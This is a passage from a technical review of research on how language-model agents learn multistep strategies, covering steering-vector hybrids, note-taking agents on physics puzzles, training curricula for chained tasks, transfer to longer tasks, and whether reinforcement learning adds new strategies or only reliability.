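Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, looked for the same hidden abilities in models' internal activity. They compared base models, which have only been pretrained, with "thinking" models, which have been trained further to reason at length. They used each thinking model's internal activity to sort its sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step. For each kind, they found a steering vector, a pattern that makes that kind of step more likely when added to the base model's internal activity.

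They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the answer. Whenever the two models disagree about the next token, the thinking model's activity determines which kind of step is due, and the software adds the matching vector to the base model. The measure of success is the share of the gap that the hybrid closes:

(hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (thinking accuracy − base accuracy).

With one 32-billion-parameter model trained by RL, the base model scored 61.1% on a mathematics test, the hybrid 81.8% and the thinking model 95.8%, so the hybrid closed 60% of the gap. Across four RL-trained models and three tests, the hybrid closed about 76% of the gap on average. The software steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens in these models, which leaves little room for the vectors to supply the answers. When the kind of step was chosen at random, the hybrid closed only 20% to 28% of the gap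 in the two models the researchers checked, and random vectors made it worse than the base model.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, which supports the idea that pretraining teaches those steps. But much of the strategy for carrying out a task is knowing when to use each step. The *MindForge* agent knew how to edit code, but after stating the right fix, it kept rerunning the original program instead of changing it. In the hybrid, the thinking model supplies the timing, which it learned by trial and error. That training used reasoning problems without tools, so the result is evidence that models need some trial and error, but not that they need practice on long tasks.

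Four other thinking models had learned by imitating the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. For these, the hybrids closed only 11% of the gap on average. One explanation is that imitation had taught the models kinds of reasoning steps that their base models lacked. If so, examples can teach a model new steps as well as bring out those it already has. The researchers acknowledge that their vectors may instead have failed to capture what imitation changed. Almost all the evidence for both groups of models comes from mathematics.

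### Trial and error without training

An agent can also learn from its attempts by keeping notes, without any change to its weights. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, HExA. One language model attempts tasks, and another compares the successes with the failures and writes down useful methods and common mistakes. The software adds the best notes to the prompt for the next attempts.

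The researchers tested HExA on physics puzzles in which the agent places a ball in a simulated scene to set off a chain of events. In the catapult puzzle, the ball must land on one arm so that the other arm throws a second ball to a target. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved none of the layouts in the two hardest puzzles when it had to answer without experimenting. With tools to test its ideas, but no notes from earlier layouts, it solved 11% of the catapult layouts and 20% of those in the other puzzle. With HExA, it solved 83% and 96% of new layouts. GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model, went from 6% to 100% on one of the puzzles and from 0% to 76% on the other.

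One catapult run shows how the notes helped. The target was at position 3.50. The agent started with the drop height recommended in its notes, and the ball landed at 4.78. It raised the drop height to shorten the throw, and the ball landed behind the catapult, at −0.92. According to the notes, small changes in height sometimes cause large jumps in landing position, and the agent should then try the midpoint between two heights instead of moving gradually from one to the other. It tried the midpoint, and the ball landed at 3.29, close enough to succeed.

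The notes and the new experiments depended on each other. With the notes but no chance to experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 19% of layouts, averaged over the two puzzles, or 45% with longer reasoning. When it was also told whether each attempt had worked, it solved 90%. Patel's saxophone students, who have only the notes of earlier students, are in the same position as the model when it solved 19%. If each student could also play for a few minutes and listen to the result, the notes might be far more useful.

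This partly supports the view that text and examples are enough. The models planned experiments, interpreted failures and wrote general lessons without any change to their weights. Some lessons carried over between puzzles. Notes from three easier puzzles raised success on the catapult from 11% to 44%, without any earlier attempts at it. Chandra and colleagues also compared HExA with RL on a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, using two puzzles. After the same number of attempts, HExA scored 23.3% to RL's 20% on the first puzzle and 12% to 6% on the second. RL needed 3.2 times as many attempts to catch up on the first and 1.5 times as many on the second.

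However, knowledge of physics from text was nearly useless in the HExA experiment until the agent could try things out. HExA learns from experience as much as any RL system does, on Silver and Sutton's broad definition. The stronger models had also been trained extensively before the experiment, probably including with RL on tasks with tools. They may have learned to experiment well in that training. If so, HExA shows that practice in one setting can prepare a model to learn quickly in another. The results suggest that models don't need new training on each kind of task, but they don't show where the general skill of experimenting came from.

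### Other agents' practice in the text

A similar doubt applies to any recent model that seems to have learned its strategies from text, because that text may include the results of other agents' trial and error. Language-model agents have spread since 2023, and their users post logs, code and bug reports online. Web text used for training today may therefore contain many agent trajectories, some of them from agents that learned through practice. Developers also add trajectories deliberately, as *AREX* does in mid-training.

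The objection is stronger for newer models. The test by Lampinen's group largely avoids it because Chinchilla dates from 2022, but that test also used the simplest task. Most of the models studied by Karan and Du and by Venhoff's group date from 2024, and the two that did best with HExA on the hardest puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra, are newer still.

Models trained only on old text offer a way around the problem. *Introducing talkie* (Willison, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model by Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford, trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. For comparison, the group's account on a model-sharing site, talkie-lm, also offers a modern model with the same architecture and amount of training computation. The talkie team showed models trained on pre-1931 text several Python functions and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem.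 The models solved some of the problems, although their training text predates digital computers. Giving talkie and the modern model the same multistep tasks with tools, and the same few examples, would help to show how much modern text contributes, though it wouldn't separate the effect of agents' logs from that of everything else written since 1931.

Even if agents' logs turn out to matter a great deal, a model that learns from them still hasn't had to practise for itself. Where the text came from matters more for strategies that nobody has written down yet, because if models learn mainly from the logs of earlier agents, some agent has to discover those strategies by trial and error first.

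## The case that short tasks do most of the work

A third view is that models need trial and error, but mostly on short tasks. For example, a model could practise reproducing a bug, finding the faulty file and correcting a function as separate exercises, then learn to combine these skills through a few complete repairs. Short exercises take less computation per attempt, and each reward is easier to learn from because it depends on fewer actions. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, have proposed versions of this view in debates about how much computation it will take to train advanced AI.

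The view could be wrong because practising the parts of a task might not improve performance on the whole task, or any improvement might not extend to tasks longer than those practised.

### Practising the parts of a repair

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, trained a 72-billion-parameter model on single steps of bug fixing and then turned it into an agent. In the single-step phase, a fixed program controlled which step came next and when to stop, and the model answered one request at a time. Each request was to name the file that probably contained the bug, rewrite the faulty code, or write a test that failed on the old code and passed on the repaired code.

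The group began with mid-training on about 150 billion tokens, including many real bug reports and repairs. It then used SFT on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, followed by RL on rewriting code and writing tests, with an outcome reward for each. The software ran the tests only to compute the reward, so the model didn't see their output or get a second try. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs, the finished model fixed 48.0% when it wrote one repair and one test per bug. It fixed 60.4% when it wrote 40 of each and the software used the tests to choose a repair.

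Yang's group then fine-tuned this model on 5,016 recordings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet working as an agent that chose its own steps. The fine-tuned agent fixed 48.6% of the bugs in a single attempt, close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 49.0%, even though it had received no RL on multistep tasks.

To see what the single-step phase contributed, the researchers fine-tuned four versions of the model on the recordings: the original and the versions after mid-training, SFT and RL. The original model reached its best score with all 5,016 recordings, or about 400 million tokens. The version after RL matched that score with only 100, or about 8 million tokens. However, with 200 or more recordings, the version after mid-training learned about as well as the version after RL. Much of the benefit therefore came from mid-training, when the model was predicting text and had not yet practised any tasks.

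That text also included about 20 billion tokens of synthetic data showing reasoning and agents' interactions. The developers used this data four times, so it made up roughly 80 of the 150 billion tokens. The model may have learned from it how the steps of a repair fit together, which its single-step exercises didn't cover.

The single-step phase did help the agent to use longer runs. After fine-tuning on all the recordings, the agent built from the original model gained little from turns beyond about the fiftieth, while the one built from the RL version was still improving after 70. Yang's group also checked each run at the moment when the agent had finished its first repair but had not yet rerun the tests. Over three runs per bug, or 1,500 runs in all, the counts were:

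| Agent built from | First repair correct | Final repair correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 484 | 578 |
| Version after RL | 605 | 718 |

Of the 140 additional successes, 121 came from the first repair and 19 from later work. So the single-step phase seems to have taught the agent mainly how to write better repairs, and only a little about how to recover from bad ones. The counts may understate the gain in recovery, because the bugs left after a better agent's first repair are probably harder.

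### Why good steps don't guarantee good chains

If a long task were only a series of short ones, better steps would improve the whole by a predictable amount. The formula p^T from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* assumes this. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption by linking school arithmetic problems so that each answer supplies a number for the next problem. In one chain, a babysitter earns $10, a wallet costs ten times that amount, and its buyer is $5 short. That 5 becomes the number of pages in each letter that someone else writes to two friends twice a week. The model sees all the problems at once and has to work out how many pages that person writes in a year.

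The starting model, Qwen2.5-3B Instruct, solved 82.8% of single problems. If its mistakes were independent, it would solve 0.828² = 68.5% of two-problem chains. It solved 35.1%. Motwani and colleagues describe the difference with the formula

s_j = p × σ_j × s_(j−1), with s_0 = 1.

Here s_j is the probability that everything up to problem j is right, and p is the probability of solving a problem on its own. The factor σ_j measures the additional reliability needed at position j, for example to keep track of earlier answers. If σ_j is always 1, the formula reduces to p^j. In this case σ_2 is 0.351/0.685, or about 0.51, so linking two problems cut the model's success rate roughly in half.

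The factor covers anything that makes a problem harder inside a chain, and some of those things may have little to do with the chain's length. For instance, a problem the model knows well may become unfamiliar when an earlier answer replaces one of its numbers.

The researchers then trained copies of the model by RL, rewarding only the final answer. The curriculum began with single problems and moved on to chains of two, three, four and five, with 200 training steps at each length. The other methods used the same amount of computation. The table shows accuracy on chains of one to five problems:

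| Training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Five-problem chains only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| All lengths in random order | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Curriculum | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

Training on single problems made the model better at them but barely helped it solve chains of problems. This counts against the simplest version of the short-task view, that a model only has to master the parts. Training only on the longest chains didn't work either, because the model solved too few of them to get useful rewards.

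Midway through the curriculum, after training on chains of up to three problems, the model solved 15.6% of four-problem chains, up from 6.7%. Most of this gain came from reaching the fourth problem with the right numbers more often. The skill needed at each new position improved less by itself. Calculated from the published accuracies, σ_3 was 0.69 before training, 0.59 after practice on chains of two, and 0.79 after practice on chains of three.

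The benefits extended somewhat beyond the practice material. The fully trained model solved 3.5% of six-problem chains, up from zero, and outperformed a model trained on single problems even when both had 128 attempts. It also improved from 5.1% to 10.5% on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, although it had practiced only on school arithmetic. *R-Horizon* (2025) describes a similar method of chaining existing problems, which improved accuracy on both single problems and chains.

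So practice in joining steps seems necessary here, but developers can easily create that practice by combining short problems. A chain of five school problems is still a short task compared with a software project, and it involves no tools. The model has all the information from the start, writes one long answer, and never has to respond to a failed test or an unexpected file.

### Why starting short saves attempts

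Motwani's group also prove that, in their model of the problem, a curriculum needs exponentially fewer attempts than training on full-length tasks. For example, if a task has 20 steps and the language model initially has an independent 50% chance of getting each one right, it will complete the whole task in only about one in a million attempts.

1. With an outcome reward and training at full length, only complete successes earn anything. They occur with probability 0.5²⁰, or about once in a million attempts. Each additional step doubles the number of attempts needed for one success.
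2. A curriculum first trains the model on the opening step until it rarely fails, then adds the next step, and so on. To complete the whole task half the time, the model needs about 96.6% reliability per step, since 0.966²⁰ ≈ 0.5.
3. When training reaches the last step, the model gets through the first 19 with a probability of about 52%. It gets the new step right half the time, so about 26% of its attempts earn a reward.
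4. As a step approaches the required reliability, failures become rare, and the model needs more attempts to learn from them. The number grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task, because longer tasks demand more reliable steps.

When a model trains on a full 40-step task from the start, only about one in a trillion attempts succeeds at first. With the curriculum, about a quarter of attempts succeed each time the model starts on a new step.

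The proof assumes that the model doesn't forget earlier steps and that each position draws on its own separate skill, apart from the general ability to solve a problem. It also requires a version of the task at every length, each with an answer that software can check. Arithmetic chains meet this requirement by construction, but a calendar repair has no obvious correct result after the third action. Rewarding each correct step gives the same saving, but it also requires a check for each step. In their survey of long-horizon agents, Chen and colleagues find that researchers increasingly use such step-by-step signals because a single final reward becomes less informative as tasks grow longer.

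How much a curriculum saves depends on how good the model is to begin with. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time already completes a 20-step task 82% of the time, so a curriculum would save little. The exponential saving matters for tasks so long that the model almost never completes them.

Long examples are often scarce, so Motwani's group also tested curricula with more short chains and fewer long ones. A mild shift towards short chains led to about the same accuracy as equal numbers of each length, but training took more computation. Developers can therefore make up for some missing long tasks by training longer on short ones.

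Agents with tools often get a simpler kind of curriculum, in which the tasks stay the same but the limit on turns rises as training goes on. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) gives a reason for this, based on experiments with web-browsing agents. With a fixed limit of 20 steps, agents learned slowly at first because the reward gave little information about which actions had helped. The longer limit eventually helped on complex sites that required exploration but made little difference on simpler ones. *AgentGym-RL* likewise starts with short interactions and lengthens them.

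*KLong* (2026) combines this approach with imitation. The model first imitates long recordings cut into pieces, then trains with RL under increasingly long time limits. *Elastic Horizon* (Gangyi Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit at the 90th percentile of the lengths of successful runs instead of following a fixed schedule. If nine in ten successful runs take at most 14 steps, the limit is about 14 steps. The agent eventually trains on longer runs in all these methods, so they support starting with short runs more than training only on short runs.

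### When short practice carries over

An agent might fail at a longer task because the task requires new skills or simply because it has more steps. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of the number of steps by keeping the rules and the kind of reasoning the same while varying how many actions a task took. In Sudoku, for example, a puzzle with more empty cells takes more actions.

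Task length alone made RL severely unstable. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), an online summary of the study, describes runs that improved steadily and then collapsed. Kim's group attributes this to too few successful attempts and the difficulty of assigning credit. If one cell out of 40 is wrong, RL can discourage the 39 correct moves too.

*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes two ways to reduce the number of steps between decisions and rewards. One lets the agent combine several steps into a single action, such as filling three Sudoku cells at once. The other divides the task into subgoals, such as completing one block of the grid. Both made training more stable and improved results on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation.

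Bundling actions can help because it gives an agent fewer chances to make a mistake. If an agent gets each action right 95% of the time, it will fill 45 cells one at a time without a mistake in only about 10% of attempts. If it can fill three cells at once just as reliably, it needs only 15 actions and succeeds about 46% of the time. The agent then receives rewards more often, and each reward applies to fewer decisions.

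Models trained on shorter tasks could handle longer ones without further training. According to WisPaper, a model trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could solve puzzles with 45. However, models struggled with puzzles that required a solving technique absent from their training.

*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (Nie, Lan and colleagues, October 2026) found much poorer transfer to longer tasks. Its agents processed tables with tools that sort, filter or change them, and each step produced a new table for a later step to use. At each step, the agent saw two possible next actions with all the details filled in, and had to choose the right one and issue the command. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained to imitate correct four-step runs, completed all 20 four-step test tasks, 5 of 20 eight-step tasks and none of 20 sixteen-step tasks. Another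 copy trained on sixteen-step runs completed 17 of 20, so a model of this size can learn to do the long tasks.

Earlier mistakes did not cause the failures. When the researchers put the four-step model into the middle of a sixteen-step task, with every earlier step done correctly, it chose the right action after the fourth step only 50.4% of the time, which is no better than guessing between the two options.

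The appearance of the task had changed. The agent's input normally included the contents of every table made so far, and a long task produces many more tables than a four-step one. Nie's group therefore tried a compact view that showed the contents of only the tables needed for the correct next action and listed the others by name. With no further training, the same model completed all 20 eight-step tasks and 18 of 20 sixteen-step tasks.

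The compact view also works as a hint, because it shows which tables are relevant. To measure this effect, the researchers named the relevant tables in both views. The model then completed 7 of 20 sixteen-step tasks with all tables visible and 19 of 20 in the compact view, so the hint explains only part of the difference. Longer prompts don't seem to be the main cause either. In a separate test on eight-step tasks, adding eight irrelevant tables made the prompts more than four times as long, but completions fell only from 8 to 7 out of 20.

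Even models trained on full-length tasks could fail when the view changed. Three copies trained on sixteen-step tasks in the compact view each completed all 50 new sixteen-step tasks in that view, but completed none when all the tables were visible.

This suggests one reason the Sudoku agents did better. Once an agent has filled 15 cells of a puzzle with 45 gaps, it has a puzzle with 30 gaps, like those it trained on. The table tasks, by contrast, start in a familiar state and become less familiar with every step. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* similarly argues that training agents to reach nearby goals carries over to distant ones if they head for a distant goal just as they would head for a waypoint along the route.

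The studies differ in other ways too. The Sudoku agents learned by RL and the table agents by imitation, and trial and error may teach rules that depend less on how a task looks. The Sudoku training also covered a range of lengths, and the longest test puzzles had 1.5 times as many gaps as the longest training puzzles, while the table tasks went from four steps in training to sixteen in testing. Model size is unlikely to matter, since Kim's group mainly used Qwen3-1.7B, according to labindex's *horizon length*, and Nie's group used it in this experiment. Training the table agents by RL on four-step tasks would help separate these explanations.

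A coding agent's log also keeps growing as it works. If the harness summarises or removes old output, step 200 may look more like step 20, and skills learned on short tasks may remain usable for longer. But the harness may also remove information needed for the next correct action. When Nie's group used a simple rule that showed only the two newest tables, the four-step model completed at most 4 of 20 sixteen-step tasks.

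### How much long training is left

Nie and colleagues also tested a larger model, with 27 billion parameters, on ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments. After imitating only short tasks of up to 24 actions, the model completed 26 of 30 attempts at new short tasks but 5 of 30 attempts at tasks of more than 40 actions. The longer tasks also differed in content, so length may not be the only reason the model did worse on them.

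Mixing longer recordings into the training didn't solve the problem. The model chose the same action as the reference run at 82% of steps, up from 70%, but across all task lengths it completed 27 of 90 attempts, down from 46. The two training sets also differed in variety, so length alone may not explain these changes. Still, an agent that copies individual actions more accurately evidently won't always finish more tasks.

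Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, measured more directly what the later parts of long recordings add. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a stronger agent's command-line work, keeping only the beginning of each recording. Each model then made eight attempts at every task in a standard test:

| Tokens kept per recording | Successful attempts | Successes after recovering from an error | Training time |
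|---|---|---|---|
| about 4,000 | 78 | 61 | 10 hours |
| about 8,000 | 97 | 72 | 22 hours |
| about 12,000 | 111 | 82 | 35 hours |
| about 16,000 | 110 | 83 | 51 hours |

Models trained on the shortest recordings had 71% as many successes as those trained on the longest, with a fifth of the training time, but they tended to stop too early. Most of the additional successes from longer recordings were runs in which the agent made an error and recovered. Extending the recordings beyond 12,000 tokens gave almost no further improvement, and the model took more steps to finish.

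Dang and colleagues then trained a model on the short beginnings and continued with the longer recordings whose later parts were already most probable under the model. The resulting model succeeded 126 times, compared with 110 for training on all the long recordings at once. With half of the long data, it succeeded 122 times, and training took 23% less time than with the full recordings.

This nearly matches the short-task view's prediction that most of the ability comes from short material and a modest amount of long material adds persistence and recovery. But the opening of a long recording differs somewhat from a short task, because the stronger agent chose its first commands to suit the whole job. Even the shortest excerpts may therefore have taught the model something about how to begin a long task.

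## Whether reinforcement learning with tools adds strategies or only reliability

When an agent succeeds more often after reinforcement learning (RL), it may have learned a new strategy, or it may be using an old one more often. If RL only makes agents use old strategies more often, they must have learned those strategies from text or imitation, and they need trial and error only to become reliable.

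Comparing pass@k before and after training helps show whether training added strategies or only reliability. If the original model, given enough attempts, solves everything the trained model solves, training probably added only reliability.

### Hundreds of attempts without training

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and problems with images, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL models did better with one attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and generally overtook them. The table follows one model, Qwen2.5-7B, as it trained on competition mathematics:

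| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model became four times as likely to solve a training problem at the first attempt, but the share it could solve at all fell slightly. RL can have this effect by making a model less varied. A model that uses an unusual method in 10% of its attempts will almost certainly try it at least once in 256 attempts. If RL cuts that rate to 0.1% in favour of a more common method, the chance falls to 23%, and the model will usually fail problems that only the unusual method solves. Less variety explains only part of the decline, however. When Yue's group made an RL model's answers as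 random as the original model's, the RL model still solved fewer problems than the original.

With so many attempts, a model might guess the right answer, so the researchers read the original model's solutions to 25 school arithmetic problems that it rarely got right. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing is even less plausible because the code has to pass every test. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 competition, the original model solved all 19 that the RL model solved, plus four more.

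These models answered in one reply, without tools, so the experiments did not test trial and error on multistep tasks with tools. Yue and colleagues suggest that the lack of multi-turn interaction may be one reason RL added no new strategies.

### Longer training and new combinations

One reply to this result is that the training was too short. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained models with RL for much longer and report strategies "inaccessible to base models, even under extensive sampling". But continuing a run doesn't always work. In one run described in *Scaling Up RL* (2025), programming scores suddenly dropped. The developers recovered by resetting the optimiser and the reference model, an earlier copy that RL encourages the model to stay close to. Progress still slowed after thousands of steps, according to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training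 Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, which proposes sampling more attempts per problem instead. Yue's group had tried this on a small scale, raising the number of attempts from 8 to 32. It helped a little, but the original model still solved more problems when both models had many attempts.

A second reply is that RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used invented functions that change strings of letters, so the answers could not have been in the model's training text. One function might reverse a string, and another might double each letter. The model could already apply each function on its own, and RL taught it to apply one to the output of another, which Yuan and colleagues count as a new skill.

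For agents, it is reasonable to count a new combination of familiar actions as a new strategy. The calendar agent's strategy consisted of familiar actions, such as running a script, printing a value and undoing an edit. They formed a strategy because of their order and the way each result determined the next action. RL could therefore produce a new strategy without teaching the model any new actions.

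Later experiments disagree about how easily RL does this:

- In *Select and Improve* (2026), models solved chains of algebra problems. RL on chains of three to five parts worked well if the model had first imitated solutions to two-part chains. Without those examples it brought no improvement, although the model could solve the parts.
- In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), RL alone left accuracy below 3% on chains of four string functions. After a phase of supervised training on combinations, accuracy was about 40%, and RL then raised it to about 50%.
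- *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained by RL on two separate mathematical skills usually failed at problems that required both.
- In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models wrote programs to simulate moving objects. After RL they solved 60–70% of problems with new combinations of features, up from almost none. They still failed when the objects moved in a qualitatively new way.

The last of these papers suggests that merging two pieces of simulation code is easier than inventing a new line of reasoning, as mathematics often requires. The model's starting point also matters, since RL worked in the first two experiments only after imitation had made some successful combinations likely.

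There is also more direct evidence that RL can extend what a model can do. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* used artificial symbol-rewriting rules, and the researchers knew everything in the pretraining data. After RL that rewarded only the final answer, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), models had to combine given numbers into a target using arithmetic. After RL, they solved problems with more numbers, using formulas of shapes they had not trained on, though some lopsided formulas remained difficult. *h1* reports a similar result for chains of school arithmetic, with an advantage that lasted at 128 attempts.

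### What a tool adds before any practice

None of those experiments involved live tools. Lin and Xu (2025) prove in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* that a tool can make new solutions possible for a model even if the model never trains with it.

Their proof uses an idealised function whose output is a random string of m bits, which nobody can predict without running the function. Suppose a task requires this output. Let P be the probability that a model with access to the function writes a particular correct solution. The same model without access has to guess all m bits, so its probability of writing that solution is

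P × 2^(−m).

With m = 20, the model without the tool is about a million times less likely to succeed. With m = 256, it will not succeed in any feasible number of attempts.

Most tasks are less extreme, because a model could in principle do the tool's work in writing. Lin and Xu's second argument is that this writing can exceed the model's token limit. A program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, but checking each number in prose takes at least ten million, and the models in their experiments could write at most 16,384. For any fixed limit, some problems are large enough that only a model with the tool can solve them by checking every number.

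Both arguments compare a model with a tool to the same model without one, so they show the benefit of having tools and not of practising with them. The experiment in the same paper mixes the two. It compares Qwen3-8B without tools to a copy that had Python and had also trained with it by RL:

| Test | Text only, 1 attempt | Python and RL, 1 attempt | Text only, 256 attempts | Python and RL, 256 attempts |
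|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| 512 hard Omni-MATH problems | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

The text-only model did not catch up, unlike the original models in the experiments by Yue's group. But access to Python alone could explain the difference. To measure the effect of practice, the researchers would also have to give the untrained model Python and 256 attempts.

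### Searches that depend on each other

Zhai and colleagues made that kind of comparison, giving the same search tool to a model before and after training. They also measured how much the model gained from using the tool repeatedly within an attempt. Their measure, pass@(k,T), is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt may use the tool at most T times.

To estimate it, they ran n attempts with the limit T and counted the successes, c. Then

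pass@(k,T) = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. With n = 64, a question that the agent answers once has a pass@(1,T) of 1.6% and a pass@(64,T) of 100%.

k and T matter separately because attempts can't share information. When one search depends on the result of another, as in finding the nationality of a film's director, the agent needs a higher T rather than a higher k, unless it already knows who the director is or happens to find the nationality directly.

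The researchers trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 200 questions, one with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and one with reinforcement learning (RL). Half of the questions compared two things, so the model could plan both searches at once, while the other half required the result of one search for the next. Each question came with ten paragraphs to search, two of them relevant. For SFT, the researchers built one example run per question from a fixed template, using the known answer and the titles of the relevant paragraphs. For RL, the model made eight attempts at a question at a time, with up to five searches per attempt, and got a reward only if its final answer matched the correct one.

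They then tested each version on 100 new questions of each kind and 100 mathematics problems without tools, with 64 attempts per question. The number of questions that each version answered at least once was:

| Test | Original | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tools | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Dependent searches | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On dependent searches, RL slightly lowered the success rate of single attempts, from 36.3% to 33.5%. The RL version matched the original with about four attempts per question and solved four more questions with 64. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL extended what the agent could do, whereas Yue's group found the opposite pattern without tools.

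### Five questions gained and one lost

The lead of four questions comes from five that only the RL version answered and one that only the original answered. A sign test shows how easily chance could produce such a split. If neither version were better, each of the six questions would be equally likely to fall either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as five to one, in either direction, is

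2 × (1 + 6) / 2⁶ ≈ 0.22.

That is weak evidence. The comparison between RL and SFT is stronger, with nine questions that only the RL version answered and one that only the SFT version did. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 2 × (1 + 10) / 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.02. The claim that SFT made the original model worse rests on seven questions lost and three gained, and the same calculation gives a probability of about 0.34.

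These tests also don't account for differences between training runs, since each kind of training was run only once. The final RL model answered 81 questions, but a copy saved 150 steps earlier answered 78, only one more than the original model.

The limit of 64 attempts adds further doubt, because a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt fails all 64 about 53% of the time. At 95% confidence, 64 failures rule out only success rates above about 4.6%. If the researchers had tested the original model again, it would probably have answered some questions it had missed and missed some it had answered.

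The results by number of searches are harder still to square with the idea that RL taught the agent to chain searches. On dependent searches, the number of questions answered within 64 attempts was:

| Searches allowed | Original | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 71 |
| 2 | 76 | 80 |
| 3 | 76 | 78 |
| 5 | 77 | 81 |

The original model answered 67 of the questions with a single search, so in practice most of them didn't require two. With only ten paragraphs to search, an agent could sometimes find the second relevant one directly or supply the missing information from memory. With one search, which made chaining impossible, the RL version already answered four more questions than the original. Allowing five searches let each version answer ten more.

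Zhai's group found that the RL version's behaviour was mostly already present in the original model. They measured how well the original model predicted the text of the RL version's successful attempts. It predicted the search queries fairly well and the reasoning about the results somewhat less well. The RL version's searches also remained varied. In 64 attempts at a question, it produced about 46 different sequences of queries, compared with 40 for the original and 15 for the SFT version, which had narrowed to something like its template.

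On the five questions that the model answered correctly only after RL, the original model usually found the right first paragraph but then repeated its first question, searched too narrowly or picked the wrong name. The RL version copied the right name into its next search. This was useful, but the original model already did it on many other questions.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL "reweights" the model's existing strategies and adds little to them. This conflicts with their claim of expanded capability, because if RL only made existing strategies more frequent, the original model would eventually have answered those five questions. The experiment is better evidence that RL preserves useful variety than that it creates new strategies. It is also weak evidence about imitation in general, because training on template recordings is a poor form of imitation.

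### The edge of competence

To avoid uncertainty about what a model had learned before RL, Zhang and colleagues pretrained their own 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then trained them with RL on problems of different lengths and counted a solution as correct only if both its steps and its answer were right.

On problems of 2 to 10 operations, RL improved the success rate on single attempts but never the success rate over 128 attempts, whichever problems it used for training. This matches the result from Yue's group. On longer problems, RL extended what the models could do, raising the success rate over 128 attempts by up to 42 percentage points. Training worked best on problems of 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range. The original model could solve these occasionally, and Zhang and colleagues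 call them the model's "edge of competence". Training worked less well on problems of 17 to 20 operations, which the original model almost never solved.

Differences in what pretraining text covers explain much of the disagreement between Yue's and Yuan's groups. Pretraining text includes a lot of ordinary mathematics and code, so RL has less to add to what a model can already solve within 256 attempts. It doesn't include the string functions that Yuan's group invented, so a model that knows only the individual functions has much more to learn about combining them.

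A second experiment tested how much the model has to know before RL. Most of the pretraining problems used one kind of story, and a small share used another, always with just two operations. RL then trained the model on both kinds, with up to 20 operations. When the second kind made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model didn't learn to solve longer problems of that kind. At 1%, it learned to solve even those with 20 operations.

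The threshold for these models therefore lies between 0.1% and 1%, and it may be quite different for larger models trained on ordinary text. One per cent of this training set is about 100 million tokens, which is a lot of practice for two-step sums. But the experiment shows that a skill can be too rare in pretraining for RL to build on, and that fairly simple examples can be enough to fix this.

### Why RL can't reward what never happens

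Because RL learns only from the model's own attempts, it can't reinforce a successful behaviour that never occurs in training. Zhai's RL run had 16,000 attempts. A behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 attempts would appear about 16 times in that run, which might be enough to learn from, but one that occurs once in 100,000 attempts would have a 15% chance of appearing at all.

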